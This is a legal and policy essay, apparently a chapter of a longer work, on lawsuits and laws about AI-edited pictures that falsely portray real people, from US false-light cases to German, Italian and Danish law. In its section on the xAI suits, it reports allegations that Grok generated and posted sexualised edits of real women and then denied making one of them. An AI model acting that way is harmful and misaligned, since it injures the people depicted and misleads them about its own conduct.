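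A strict filter would have stopped the propagandist, but also the Times reporters who used Gemini and Grok to show how easily anyone could have faked the picture. Still, a request to add tears to this photograph contains more warning signs than a request to add a gown to a holiday snapshot. A safety model that checks the uploaded photograph could detect the handcuffs and badge and flag the picture as one that people may rely on as a record of an arrest. The provider could then decline the edit or visibly label the result, without knowing who the woman was or what she had agreed to. The model would sometimes be wrong, for instance about a still from a police drama.

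EFF sees no need for new law in Levy Armstrong's case, because the government was misusing the technology and could stop. It adds that any reputable news organisation would dismiss an employee who altered a photograph this way. Both points apply to a publisher with a name and a reputation. They don't help Loiek, because the people behind Natasha had no employer to dismiss them and no voters to answer to.

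Loiek's best protection would have been a consent check before anyone could generate the first video. A company that animates people's faces is better placed to run one than a company that edits photos. It can require the person to record a short statement of permission on camera and compare that face with the one in the footage, much as Sora's characters feature had people record themselves. If Loiek is right that the clones came from HeyGen's tool, any check the company had failed to stop them. Reporting tools could not make up for that, because she could not report the videos until somebody told her they existed. They were on apps made for an audience in another country, and strangers had to ask her whether she spoke the language used in them.

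## American courts on false but non-sexual portrayals

American courts ruled on retouched photographs and falsely attributed feelings long before image models existed. Several leading cases come from New York, which has never adopted the tort of false light. In 1902 its highest court rejected a claim by a woman whose picture a company had put on its flour bags without her consent. The court found no right of privacy in the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, but said the legislature could create one, which it did a year later. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), let people sue anyone who uses their name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

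As written, New York's statute resembles the tort of appropriation of likeness, since it mentions neither falsehood nor offence. The state's courts later stretched it to cover false portrayals.

### A release that did not cover retouching

In December 1954 Mary Jane Russell, a leading fashion model, posed for the photographer Richard Avedon in bed with an educational book. A male model lay reading in the next bed. The picture advertised Marboro, a chain of bookshops, which later sold the negative for $200 to Springs Mills, a maker of bedsheets. According to Russell's complaint, Springs retouched the picture to add an elderly companion reading a book that Springs had advertised as too vulgar for editors to print. Springs ran the new advertisement in national magazines and invited readers to supply a caption. Russell alleged that it made her look like a call girl waiting for a customer.

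She had signed a release that allowed Avedon, advertisers and their successors "unrestricted use" of her picture and waived her right to inspect the result. She sued for breach of contract, for libel and under the Civil Rights Law, but did not plead false light.

In *Russell v. Marboro Books* (1959), trial judge Matthew Levy dismissed the contract claim because the release plainly allowed Marboro to sell the photograph. Springs could have used the original to sell sheets, without the offensive text. But Levy held that a picture "altered sufficiently in situation, emphasis, background or context" becomes a different picture, which the release does not cover. He left it to a jury to decide how much Springs had changed the picture and whether Russell had agreed to the changes.

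Levy relied partly on a case in which a telegraph company had altered an actor's picture to show him sending his admirers a telegram. The judge in that case held that permission to use a true picture did not cover a composite. Springs argued that nobody could think less of a model for playing a part, since everyone knows that models pose. Levy answered that actors who play degrading roles have agreed to play them.

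The ruling decided only that Russell's claim could go ahead, and it depended on an advertisement and an alleged libel. But Levy's reasoning about consent also applies to pictures that nobody sells. Someone who lets others use her photograph has not agreed to let them change what it shows about her. A release can permit such changes, however. Another model had signed a release that allowed distorted pictures, and when a magazine retouched her to look bald, an appeal court let the magazine argue that she had accepted this.

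### A flattering life that never happened

Warren Spahn was a famous baseball pitcher for the Milwaukee Braves. In *The Warren Spahn Story*, a biography for children, Milton Shapiro made up conversations, incidents and private thoughts, including scenes from Spahn's courtship, marriage and war service. Shapiro wrote that Spahn had earned a Bronze Star, although the Army had told Shapiro that he hadn't (it added that its records were not absolutely accurate). Shapiro had never interviewed Spahn, his family or any player who knew him.

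Warren Spahn, a famous pitcher, sued the publisher Julian Messner under New York's Civil Rights Law over a book about him. The trial judge, Jacob Markowitz, quoted Spahn's complaint that the publisher had used his name and private life "to create for profit a fictionalized and dramatic story". Markowitz banned the book and awarded Spahn $10,000. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the judgment in 1966 in *Warren E. Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc*, and called the book an "unauthorized exploitation of his personality". The judges accepted that a famous pitcher has little privacy where his career is concerned. But they distinguished privacy from personality, and held that Spahn's fame did not entitle a publisher to sell an invented version of him.

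The Supreme Court then sent the case back because it had meanwhile ruled on a similar New York claim by James Hill.

### The fault standard

In 1952, three escaped convicts held Hill, his wife and their five children hostage in their Pennsylvania home for 19 hours. Hill told reporters that the men had been courteous and nonviolent. *The Desperate Hours*, a novel and then a play, told of a similar family whose captors beat the father and son. In 1955, *Life* magazine photographed the play's actors in the Hills' former house and presented the play as a re-enactment of the family's experience. The article portrayed the family as heroic, so Hill's complaint, like Spahn's, concerned a falsehood that flattered him. His case reached the Supreme Court.

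The Court set aside Hill's award of $30,000. The justices held that New York could not punish a false report on a matter of public interest unless the publisher knew that it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They reasoned that journalists inevitably make mistakes and that fear of damages would lead publishers to avoid lawful stories as well. The evidence about *Life* was mixed. Its staff had cut the words "somewhat fictionalized" from a draft, but the editor testified that he sincerely believed the play's "heart and soul" was the Hill incident. The trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find knowing or reckless falsehood.

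The justices also observed in a footnote that the main injury in such cases is the distress of being falsely exposed to the public, and that even a flattering portrayal could justify damages.

This standard gives little protection to anyone who alters a photograph and passes it off as genuine, because a person who asks a model to add tears to a calm face knows the tears are false. It does protect someone who reposts the picture in good faith. It is less clear how the standard would apply to the model's provider. A jury could examine the notes and testimony of an editor at *Life*, but an image model may produce a picture before any employee has seen the request.

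When the case returned to New York, the judges upheld Spahn's award by four votes to two. The publisher argued that children's biographies customarily contain invented dialogue. Keating (1967), in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc*, answered for the majority that the publisher was trying to justify the falsehoods, not denying that the author knew of them. He wrote that a licence to invent so freely would destroy a public figure's limited right to be free of commercial exploitation.

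Judge Francis Bergan dissented. He pointed out that every writer of fiction knows the story is untrue, so a test designed for journalists would condemn all fiction about real people. He read "calculated falsehood" as implying an intention to injure, and would have denied a remedy to a willing public figure whom the fiction had not hurt and was not designed to hurt. The majority required no proof that the book had hurt Spahn, only that the publisher had knowingly used his name to sell a false account of his life. But the ruling rested on a statute about trade, so it does not show that an unsold falsehood would be wrong.

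### A widow the reporter never met

The Supreme Court considered a false light claim in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974). Melvin Cantrell had died when a bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in December 1967. Five months after covering his funeral, Joseph Eszterhas of the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* visited the family's home with a photographer. Cantrell's widow, Margaret, was out throughout the visit, but Eszterhas wrote that she wore "the same mask of non-expression she wore at the funeral" and would not talk about what had happened. He also misdescribed the family's poverty and the state of the house.

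Margaret Cantrell and four of her children sued, claiming that the article had made them objects of pity and ridicule. The jury found for her and her eldest son. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co* puts the award at $60,000. The trial judge had struck out the claim for punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish a defendant, finding no evidence of "malice". An appeals court overturned the verdict because of that finding.

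Justice Potter Stewart, writing for eight of the nine justices, explained that the appeal court had confused two meanings of "malice". In the ordinary law of damages, malice is ill will towards a person or wanton disregard of their rights. In the constitutional test, "actual malice" means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about its truth. Eszterhas knew that he had not seen Margaret Cantrell, though he may have borne her no ill will. The Court restored the verdict against him and the newspaper that employed him.

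The justices cleared the photographer because undisputed evidence showed that his 50 pictures were accurate. The family presumably found the photographs as unwelcome as the text they illustrated, but it could not win a false-light claim over accurate ones.

A blank expression is not shameful, so the case supports the idea that inventing a person's feelings can wrong them. The support is limited because the article contained other falsehoods, and the justices did not consider whether the line about her face would have been enough by itself. They also did not decide whether a state may adopt a lower standard of fault when the person portrayed is a private individual, because nobody had objected to the jury instructions. William Douglas, the only dissenter, thought the press should not have to pay damages for such reporting.

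### Offence, news and transformation

A false-light claimant must prove that the portrayal would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Spahn and Russell did not have to prove this because New York's statute does not require it. The Restatement's commentary excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong date or address, and limits the tort to major misrepresentations of someone's character, history, activities or beliefs. In one of its examples, a Democrat signs a nominating petition and then discovers that the candidate is a Republican. He can sue if the organiser refuses to remove his name and keeps circulating the petition. Being a Republican is respectable, so the offence lies in publicly assigning him a political allegiance that he rejects.

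Courts have been less generous to plaintiffs when a picture illustrates a subject of public interest. Jamie Messenger, a 14-year-old aspiring model, posed for *YM* magazine, which printed her photographs beside a letter from an anonymous girl who had been drinking and had sex with three men. Readers could easily have taken her for the writer. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Photographs illustrating newsworthy topic not actionable* (2000) reports that New York's highest court denied her recovery under the Civil Rights Law. Under the ruling, a publisher is not liable for the false impression that a picture and a newsworthy article create together, as long as the picture relates to the article and the article is not a disguised advertisement.

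Defendants in right-of-publicity cases can also invoke the transformative-use test, which the California Supreme Court adopted in 2001. In that case, an artist had sold T-shirts bearing his drawing of the comedy trio the Three Stooges. The court found that he had merely reproduced their likeness rather than using it as raw material for something of his own. Two years later, the same court protected a comic book whose half-human, half-worm villains were based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. In 2013, a federal appeal court refused the defence to the maker of a video game that realistically depicted a college quarterback playing football.

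In these cases, altering a likeness helps the defendant, whereas in Russell's case it helped the model. Levy asked whether a model's consent extended to a changed picture, while the California judges asked whether the seller was trading on somebody's fame or on his own creative work. A realistic edit has something in common with both of the California examples. It changes the person, as the comic book did, but it only works if viewers still recognise her and believe what they see, as in the game. A judge could reasonably find that a typed request for different clothes adds too little creative work to qualify. But a provider that borrowed the test for its usage policy, and allowed any edit that changed a person enough, would have it backwards, because the policy would give the most protection to the edits that most change who someone seems to be.

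### "Own use or benefit" without a sale

Because the "use or benefit" in § 652C need not be financial, the tort of appropriation can reach a political or moral campaign that sells nothing. The strongest claim would be against a campaign that presents someone as its supporter. In 1941 Oregon's highest court let a man sue a department store that had used his name without permission on a telegram urging the governor to veto a bill. The bill threatened the store's optical department, so the store's interest was partly commercial, but it had taken his apparent political backing.

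A campaign that mocks people is harder to fit under the Restatement's section on appropriation. Under its commentary, publishing a likeness is not appropriation if the purpose is something other than exploiting the person's reputation, prestige or other value. An account that edits a little-known woman's photograph to shame her is not exploiting her prestige, since she has none with its audience. Her lawyer could reply that the account benefits by using her face to gain attention and followers. But if mocking someone to make a point counted as a benefit, every hostile cartoon would be an appropriation, and judges would have to rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech to keep the tort from restricting political argument.

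A statute's wording can decide whether a portrayal is unlawful. In *Lahiri v. Daily Mirror, Inc.* (1937), Justice Bernard Shientag defined "advertising purposes" under New York's statute as a solicitation for patronage. A campaign to shame people for their clothes does not solicit customers, though it might if it used the pictures to sell merchandise or subscriptions.

### States without false light

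Several state supreme courts have refused to recognise false light. In Minnesota, Elli Lake and Melissa Weber sued Wal-Mart in 1996 because a photograph of them naked in a shower, which they had left at a store for developing, was circulating in their community. Blatz (1998), in *Lake vs. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, accepted three privacy torts, including appropriation, but not false light. She reasoned that most false-light claims could be brought as defamation, and that the rest would let people sue over speech without the restrictions that protect defendants in defamation cases.

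Chief Justice Blatz conceded that some hurtful falsehoods would go without a remedy, but judged that there were too few to justify the risk to free speech. Such falsehoods matter more for image editing than they did for newspapers, because a realistic picture of a woman in a headscarf, or of an activist in tears, may be false and painful without damaging her reputation. Blatz described defamation as concerned with harm in the external world and false light with harm to a person's "inner self", but her reasoning leaves out people who suffer the second kind of harm.

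The refusal also means that Nekima Levy Armstrong, who was arrested in Minnesota, would probably have to plead the White House's picture as defamation. Another obstacle is that federal law bars most libel and misrepresentation claims against the government.

Blatz followed the Texas Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Cain v. Hearst*. Clyde Cain, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had sued the Hearst newspaper company for false light. Justice Raul Gonzalez, writing for a majority of five, rejected the tort because it largely duplicated defamation but lacked many of its procedural limits. Some states had addressed the missing limits by applying those of defamation to false light, but the majority thought the small gain in protection would still not justify the chilling effect on speech. The dissent objected that the majority was abandoning the rule in most states and leaving an injured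 person without a complete remedy.

The Colorado Supreme Court also declined to recognize false light in 2002, after Eddie Bueno sued the *Rocky Mountain News* over a long article headed "Denver's Biggest Crime Family". The court found that false light protected much the same interests as defamation and deterred much the same conduct. It was also troubled that the claim was partly subjective, since a publisher cannot easily predict what a particular person will find offensive. It sent the case back so that a lower court could consider Bueno's defamation claim.

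The newsletter of Jews for Jesus, a Christian missionary group, reported that Edith Rapp, a Jewish woman, had come to accept the group's beliefs. She said this was untrue. In *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), Florida's supreme court rejected false light for the usual reasons, but it held that a statement can be defamatory if it damages someone in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority" of the community, even if most people would think no less of her. On that reasoning, a devout woman could sue over a picture that would disgrace her in her own congregation, while a secular woman whose friends merely found the same picture odd probably could not.

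Overlap with defamation is therefore a better reason for rejecting the tort in Florida than in a state whose defamation law considers only what most people would think. The free-speech argument is weaker for a usage policy than for a court, because a company that declines to make a picture does not impose damages, and the user can still draw it, describe it or make it with other software. But a user refused by an automated filter has no jury to hear an explanation, so a vague rule can still discourage lawful satire.

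### Suits against xAI

The main American lawsuits over AI-edited pictures concern sexual images, but some of their claims do not depend on sexual content. In January 2026 a woman sued xAI as Jane Doe in federal court in California after Grok edited her photograph. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists her claims, which include appropriation of likeness, violation of California's right of publicity, defamation, negligence and defective design. California also recognises false light, but it is not on the list, perhaps because her lawyers expected xAI to reply that everyone knew the pictures were fake.

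Doe wants to represent everyone whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent, so the class would not include a woman whom Grok edited to wear a headscarf. But if the court accepts the appropriation claim because xAI profited from using someone's likeness without permission, that woman could use the same reasoning in her own suit. Doe argues that xAI chose to "capitalize" on demand for humiliating pictures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (2026). She also alleges that X refused to remove her picture, and that Grok apologised to her but denied making it.

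Levy faced a comparable question when he had to decide whether Marboro could be liable for selling the negative that Springs retouched. He found no precedent either way. He reasoned that a seller who knew that the buyer meant to distort the photograph and defame the model would have given "substantial assistance" to the wrong. Most image-model providers can say that they don't know what a user plans to do. That defence is weaker for xAI, because its own chatbot made the alteration and posted it.

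A suit in San José, apparently the same one, is now partly a contract dispute, because xAI has asked the court to halt it under the company's terms of service. KQED reports that the plaintiffs responded that xAI has produced no screenshots of its sign-up screens. One plaintiff opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later changes. People with no X account should be in a stronger position, because they never agreed to any terms. The judge has also refused to withdraw an order letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms, which allows them to object to the pictures without attaching their real names to them.

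Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, filed a separate suit in New York on 15 January. Bloomberg Law reports her allegation that Grok altered real photographs of her, some taken when she was a child, into sexual images. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be her case, a federal judge ordered a transfer to Texas and then declined to delay it while she asked an appeal court to intervene. Texas is one of the states that reject false light claims, but a transfer alone does not settle which state's law applies.

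Three Tennessee teenagers brought another class action against Musk's company. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the suit also named Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the case concerns sexual images of children. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's suit comes closest to a claim over a non-sexual edit, because her allegations include the removal of her hijab. If a court considers that allegation separately, it will have to decide whether uncovering a woman's hair wrongs her when the rest of the picture would pass a nudity filter.

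## The German Telekom photomontage: a manager's altered face

In 2000 a German business magazine illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom's troubles with a photomontage of a man in a business suit. He sat on a huge, crumbling T in the company's magenta and looked up as if nothing were wrong. The montage combined the head of the company's chairman, taken from a photograph, with another person's body. DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) identifies the chairman as Ron Sommer and the magazine as *Wirtschaftswoche*.

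Sommer objected to the changes to his face, not to being shown sitting on the T. He said that, compared with the original photograph, his face was longer, his cheeks and chin were fleshier and his skin was paler. He also said that the head was too small for the body and sat so low that his neck looked short and thick. The publisher admitted only to stretching the head by 5% for technical reasons, which adds 1.5 millimetres to a head three centimetres high. The courts never established whether anyone had altered it further.

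The edit barely counts as identity-altering, since readers still saw the same businessman. But if making someone's face slightly heavier can infringe their rights, a woman edited into a gown or headscarf she would never wear has a stronger claim.

### Can a court judge the head on its own?

Sommer asked for an injunction to stop publication of the picture, and two courts granted it. They accepted that freedom of opinion protected the montage as satire, but they considered the head separately because it looked realistic and was not itself satirical. They therefore treated altering it to Sommer's disadvantage as a false statement of fact.

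In September 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, threw out the injunction. *Chairman Must Put Up With Satirical Photomontage* (Hilger, 2003) summarises the ruling. The judges doubted that the slight change had infringed Sommer's rights at all, and held that a court must assess a satirical picture as a whole, just like a satirical text. They reasoned that readers could see the scene was a montage and had no reason to expect a fully realistic portrait. Sommer had to put up with even an unflattering face because the picture dealt with his responsibility for the state of the company, a matter of significant public interest.

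There is good reason to judge satire as a whole, since few jokes would survive if lawyers could test each part for accuracy. Sommer argued in a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court that judging it as a whole would let editors make anyone look as bad as possible, so long as they put the altered face into a collage.

On 14 February 2005, in case 1 BvR 240/04, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) agreed with Sommer. The court did not object to the joke itself (BVerfG 2005, English translation). The montage showed Sommer enthroned and unconcerned on top of his company's problems, and the magazine was free to express that opinion. Courts look at satire as a whole so that a critic does not lose protection over an isolated fragment, but the judges saw no reason why this method should remove all protection from a person whose face someone had secretly altered.

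They treated the face as a separate message because a photograph conveys, without words, what someone looks like. "Photos suggest authenticity", they wrote, and nothing in this one, including the obvious fakery around the head, showed readers that someone had altered the features. Readers could know that the man was not really sitting on a giant letter and still believe that he had a thick neck.

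By this reasoning, the White House could not defend its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong by pointing to the memes it usually posts, just as the magazine could not defend its photomontage by pointing to the crumbling T.

### Good intentions and flattering results

The judges also held that a hidden manipulation affects the right of personality whether someone makes it "with a good intention or with an intent to harm". It also doesn't matter whether readers think the person looks better or worse. The Federal Constitutional Court (2005) explains in its English abstract of the ruling that the picture's implied claim about the person's appearance is incorrect either way.

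New York's courts had also protected Warren Spahn from a flattering falsehood, but they ended up requiring proof that the publisher was at fault. Sommer did not have to prove fault, because German law requires it for damages but not for an injunction against an infringement.

"Affect" is weaker than "violate" because German judges first decide whether conduct interferes with the right of personality, and then whether something else, usually freedom of opinion, justifies the interference. A magazine with good intentions can still interfere with that right, but it can win if its interest in publishing weighs more. A hidden falsehood makes that difficult. The judges reasoned that freedom of opinion does not protect false information, because such information does not help anyone form an accurate opinion.

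This answers part of Joanne Jang's objection to refusing requests for particular features. Under the German reasoning, nobody has to decide whether a headscarf, a heavy body or dark skin is an insult. The woman in the gown can object simply because the picture is untrue about her. For the same reason, Paul Joseph Watson's description of DignifAI as "a force for good" would not be a defence for an edit that its maker passed off as real.

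The German rule also covers changes that an editing model makes unasked. If a user asks for a cleaner background and the model also slims the person's nose, the user who posts the result has unintentionally published a false portrait. The person shown may have a complaint under the German rule, though she would have none under a rule that required malice. A fair remedy would be to take the picture down without punishing anybody.

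The rule's obvious drawback is that it covers a lot of ordinary retouching. Portrait photographers remove spots and double chins, and phones smooth skin by default. Customers who order retouching have agreed to it, but the guests in a wedding photograph usually have not. If the bride posts a version in which everyone looks a little thinner, she has posted a flattering but false image of each guest. To be usable, the rule needs a minimum degree of alteration below which it doesn't apply.

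### How much the judges left open

The Federal Constitutional Court quashed the 2003 judgment and sent the case back to the Federal Court of Justice, but it did not ban the montage. Nobody had settled whether the face had changed more than the technique made unavoidable, or whether readers could notice the change. DW simplified the ruling when it reported that German media could no longer manipulate photographs unless the changes were clearly visible.

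They recognised several limits. Readers can usually see the distortion in a caricature, so they don't conclude that the person looks like that. Changes that come only from reproduction and don't affect what the picture conveys do not make it false. The person's consent also removes the problem. Nobody has a right to be seen by others only as they would like to see themselves.

The last limit means that Levy Armstrong could not have used Sommer's argument against the unaltered photograph that Kristi Noem posted, however unwelcome it was, because the photograph showed her as she looked. She could have used the argument against the White House's altered version. Sommer had also complained about a change to his skin tone, although his had become paler and hers darker.

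The judges also accepted that a change might be too trivial to matter if people could recognise it only by comparing the picture very closely with the original. This seems at first to undercut the rest of the order. Sommer complained that the manipulation worked because readers could not see it, yet under this exception the difficulty of seeing it might count against him.

The two ideas are compatible if one separates what readers can see in the published picture alone from what they could see with the original beside it. Edits that are obvious in the published picture deceive nobody, and edits that are hard to find even beside the original are too small to bother with. In between are edits that nobody would suspect from the picture alone but anyone would notice beside the original. The crying picture of Levy Armstrong and the gown belong in this middle group, but the 5% change to Sommer's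 face may not.

A provider's software could apply part of this test better than a court could in 2005. It has both the original and the altered image, so it can measure how much the face, skin and clothes have changed.

The rule in OpenAI's usage policies on using a person's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity" closely resembles the German reasoning. Both apply when consent is missing and people could take the picture for real, whether or not it is insulting. The German judges also exempted trivial changes and weighed the person's rights against free speech, but OpenAI's wording includes neither step.

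### German law and deepfakes

AI has enabled more people to make such pictures, but it has changed the legal argument less. In its 2005 order, the court already noted that altering a face had become relatively easy. Viktoria Kraetzig, a legal scholar interviewed on a podcast by the German digital-ethics centre ZEVEDI, thinks that German civil law handles deepfakes well through the general right of personality, and that the problem is enforcing it online.

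In March 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt ruled on a case brought by Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter who had found AI-made videos on Facebook in which he seemed to advertise weight-loss products. After he notified Meta about one video, a nearly identical one appeared. The court held that once a platform knows about an unlawful post, it must also look for and block others with the same meaning, such as copies with a different crop or colour filter, without a new notice for each. That would help a woman whose edited picture strangers keep reposting, though someone still has to find the first copy, and Olga Loiek needed her followers to do that.

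The same court ruled in January 2025 that falsifying someone's quotations infringes the right of personality, according to the media-law journal AfP (2025). The false quotations are comparable to the false picture of Sommer's face. The journal also lists a Hamburg decision from that spring in which someone recognisable as the model for a character in a novel failed to get an injunction. In the Spahn case, Judge Francis Bergan worried that protection against falsehood would condemn all fiction about real people. That worry has less force in a system that treats novels and photographs differently, since people don't read a novel as a record of what somebody did.

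Germany has no specific criminal offence for deepfakes. On 11 July 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, voted to send parliament a bill to create one, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025). The Bundesrat had approved the same text a year earlier. The reasons for the bill, printed by the Bundestag (2025), cover more than sexual pictures. They include deepfakes that discredit political opponents and "shock calls" in which fraudsters imitate a close relative's voice. The bill's sponsors argue that existing offences cover such conduct only in part and miss what is really wrong with it.

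The lawyer Teichmann (2025) likewise argues in *Strafrechtlicher Persönlichkeitsschutz vor Deepfakes* that the offences of insult and defamation do not capture the particular wrong of a technically sophisticated deception. They do not capture the wrong of a hidden modesty edit either.

### Veronesi and the right to personal identity

Sommer's case concerned his appearance. Many identity-altering edits matter more for what they suggest about a person's beliefs, and Italian judges have developed a right that directly covers such edits.

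A cigarette manufacturer took sentences from an interview with Umberto Veronesi, a well-known cancer specialist, and put them into an advertisement laid out like a magazine article. Veronesi had spoken the words, but there they made a doctor who opposed smoking seem to recommend a brand of cigarettes. In 1985 Italy's Court of Cassation, its highest ordinary court, ruled in his favour. The judges recognised a person's interest in not having others distort the intellectual, political, religious or professional outlook they have shown in their dealings with the world.

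Pino (2010), in *L'identità personale*, describes the right to personal identity as a right to the correct representation of one's personality. A Rome judge first recognised it in 1974, after campaigners against divorce used a photograph of a couple who supported divorce on a poster. The campaigners misrepresented the couple without retouching the photograph, by printing a slogan beside it, much as a flag and a script made Loiek appear Russian.

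Defamation law would have done little for these people. The poster falsely presented the couple as opponents of divorce, but this did not disgrace them, because plenty of respectable Italians opposed divorce in 1974. The Restatement's example of a Democrat whose name appears on a Republican petition involves much the same complaint, but the Democrat also has to show that the mistake is highly offensive.

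A right to a correct picture of one's personality could easily block biography and criticism, since few people agree with what others write about them. Italian lawyers have worried that it might become a vague right to be oneself. The Court of Cassation responded by basing the right on what a person has expressed or shown in public and what others could find out with ordinary care. Veronesi could point to his career, but someone who privately considers himself a moderate and has spent ten years giving extremist speeches cannot complain when a newspaper calls him an extremist.

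Whether a headscarf edited into a photograph misrepresents a woman therefore depends on the evidence. A woman who appears bareheaded in every public picture and has written about leaving her faith can show that it does. If a private person has only one public photograph, a court might conclude only that she wasn't wearing a scarf that day. The Italian right therefore gives private people, whom image editors expose most, less protection than a famous doctor, unless they have other proof of how they live.

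### The gown, hidden and labelled

Suppose the man with the beach photograph posts the gown version without comment, and people take it for real. The German order concerned facial features, and a court could treat clothes differently because they change from day to day. But the judges wrote of a person's appearance in general, and the picture misrepresents how this woman looked on that beach. He could not defend himself by saying that gowns are respectable or that he meant well. The false information contributes to no public debate, so he would probably lose.

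If he writes "edited with AI" under it and puts the original beside it, nobody forms a false belief, and the argument from hidden alteration fails. According to Schoenthal (2005), in *Personality Rights Violated by Manipulated Photos*, the decision applied to satirical pictures that carried no indication of manipulation.

The woman still has a claim in Germany, because the law on a person's own image does not depend on falsehood. Universität Greifswald's media-law lecture notes, *Personenberichterstattung* (2026), set out the rules, which come from a 1907 statute. Anyone who distributes or publicly displays a person's portrait generally needs that person's consent. Drawings count as portraits, and it is enough that the subject has good reason to think someone could recognise them. This test would suit Loiek, whose followers did recognise her, better than a rule about what the public believed.

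A person who posts a photograph of herself does not agree to every use of it. The notes cite a 1985 ruling on a nude photograph that its subject had released only for teaching human biology. Consent can be limited in that way. Similarly, Mary Jane Russell's release in New York did not cover a substantially altered picture.

The main exception is for pictures from contemporary history, which the media may publish without consent. Courts weigh the public's interest in the information against the person's interest in protection, and the exception can fail if a picture distorts the person or takes them out of context in a way that changes its meaning. The picture of Elon Musk in a computer-generated suit would very likely qualify, because it is an open joke about one of the most powerful men in the world. The case is weaker for the woman on the beach. How women dress online is a subject of public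 debate, but people can have that debate without using her face. The notes also describe protection against a "pillory effect", meaning exposure that shuts a person out of the community, which fits what DignifAI's organisers were trying to do when they named and tagged women.

German law thus distinguishes the Musk edit from the others by the public role of the person shown, without a special rule for women or clothes.

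If the man keeps the gown picture on his phone, the answer is less certain. The image statute covers only distribution and public display, and the 2005 order referred to pictures that somebody makes accessible to others. According to the Greifswald notes, merely making a picture can infringe the general right of personality, depending on the circumstances, so her authority interest is least protected in this case.

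The birthday card showing the sister in a Victorian gown may technically violate the image statute if her brother hands out copies without asking her. Nothing happens, because only she can object and she finds it funny. A provider that turned the German consent rule into an automatic filter would refuse the card anyway. A complaint procedure like the one Google offers for Gemini would leave it to her to object.

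## Denmark's likeness bill and other laws that do not depend on sexual content

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a likeness bill on 8 October 2026. At that time, Denmark had no law giving people a copyright in their own faces, although commentators often credit it with one. Stampe hoped the law would take effect at the start of 2027, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that parliament still had to approve it first.

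Missed start dates explain much of the confusion. Nine parties, including Stampe's, agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the Danish Ministry of Culture published their agreement. The ministry then consulted on a first draft and aimed to have the law in force on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Bech-Bruun's *Proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics and artists' performances*. In January, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported that the law would start in July instead. Yet five days before the March date, Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) said that Denmark had "become the first country in the EU" to protect image and voice specifically. On 1 June, IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described a draft, on which the European Commission had commented in February.

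The ministry explained the plan at length in its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark submitted to the Commission. That version would take effect on 1 July 2026, so the October bill may differ in detail.

### Section 73a, term by term

The Danish draft bill would add a section 73a to the Copyright Act. The section would prohibit making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without the person's consent.

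"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with a real picture or recording of the person. A picture that gives someone neon green skin and pink eyes would probably fall outside the rule, while one that adds discreet fangs or elf ears might still be covered. A digital portrait that looks like a painting would be lawful. A clear label lowers the risk of confusion and would usually make the imitation lawful too, though the ministry does not promise that it always will.

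"Digitally generated" covers any technological means, including simple editing software. That would matter for DignifAI because reporters could not tell whether its participants used AI or Photoshop. "Physical characteristics" include appearance, voice and movements.

The rule applies only to publication. Anyone could still make an imitation or show it at a private party, so the gown picture on its maker's phone and the birthday card of the sister in Victorian dress would both be lawful. In its comments on a parallel rule for performers, the ministry reasons that the harm requiring protection comes from publishing an imitation, not from making it.

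Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and whoever publishes the imitation must prove that it was given. A user who only ticked a box on Sora to say that a friend had agreed would struggle to do so. People could withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication, and contract law would still apply to any contractual promise.

Protection would last for 50 years after the year of a person's death. The ministry wanted to spare relatives and protect the historical record, but thought permanent protection would restrict expression too much. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his protection would have ended at the end of 2018, seven years before OpenAI paused videos of him.

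Foreigners would have the same right as Danes. Olga Loiek could therefore have objected to "Natasha" on a platform that showed the videos in Denmark, though the law would not have stopped the videos from being shown in China.

### What the bill adds to existing Danish law

Section 264e of Denmark's Criminal Code can already apply to non-sexual edits. People face a fine or up to six months in prison if they share material that uses someone's name or picture to manipulate that person's appearance improperly. The section lists sexual material only as one example. Parody, art and purely private uses may count as proper, and judges decide case by case. Victims normally have to bring the prosecution themselves.

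Making such material without sharing it is an offence only if it is sexual. Danish lawmakers have thus given sexual privacy special status, as Bariach and colleagues do in their list of likeness harms.

Section 73a would not require impropriety or intention, so a person who carelessly reposted an imitation would infringe it, as would someone who meant well. However, the infringement would not be a crime. A court could order the imitation's removal and award compensation under the general civil rules. Arab Times' *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* reported that social media users were unlikely to face fines or prison.

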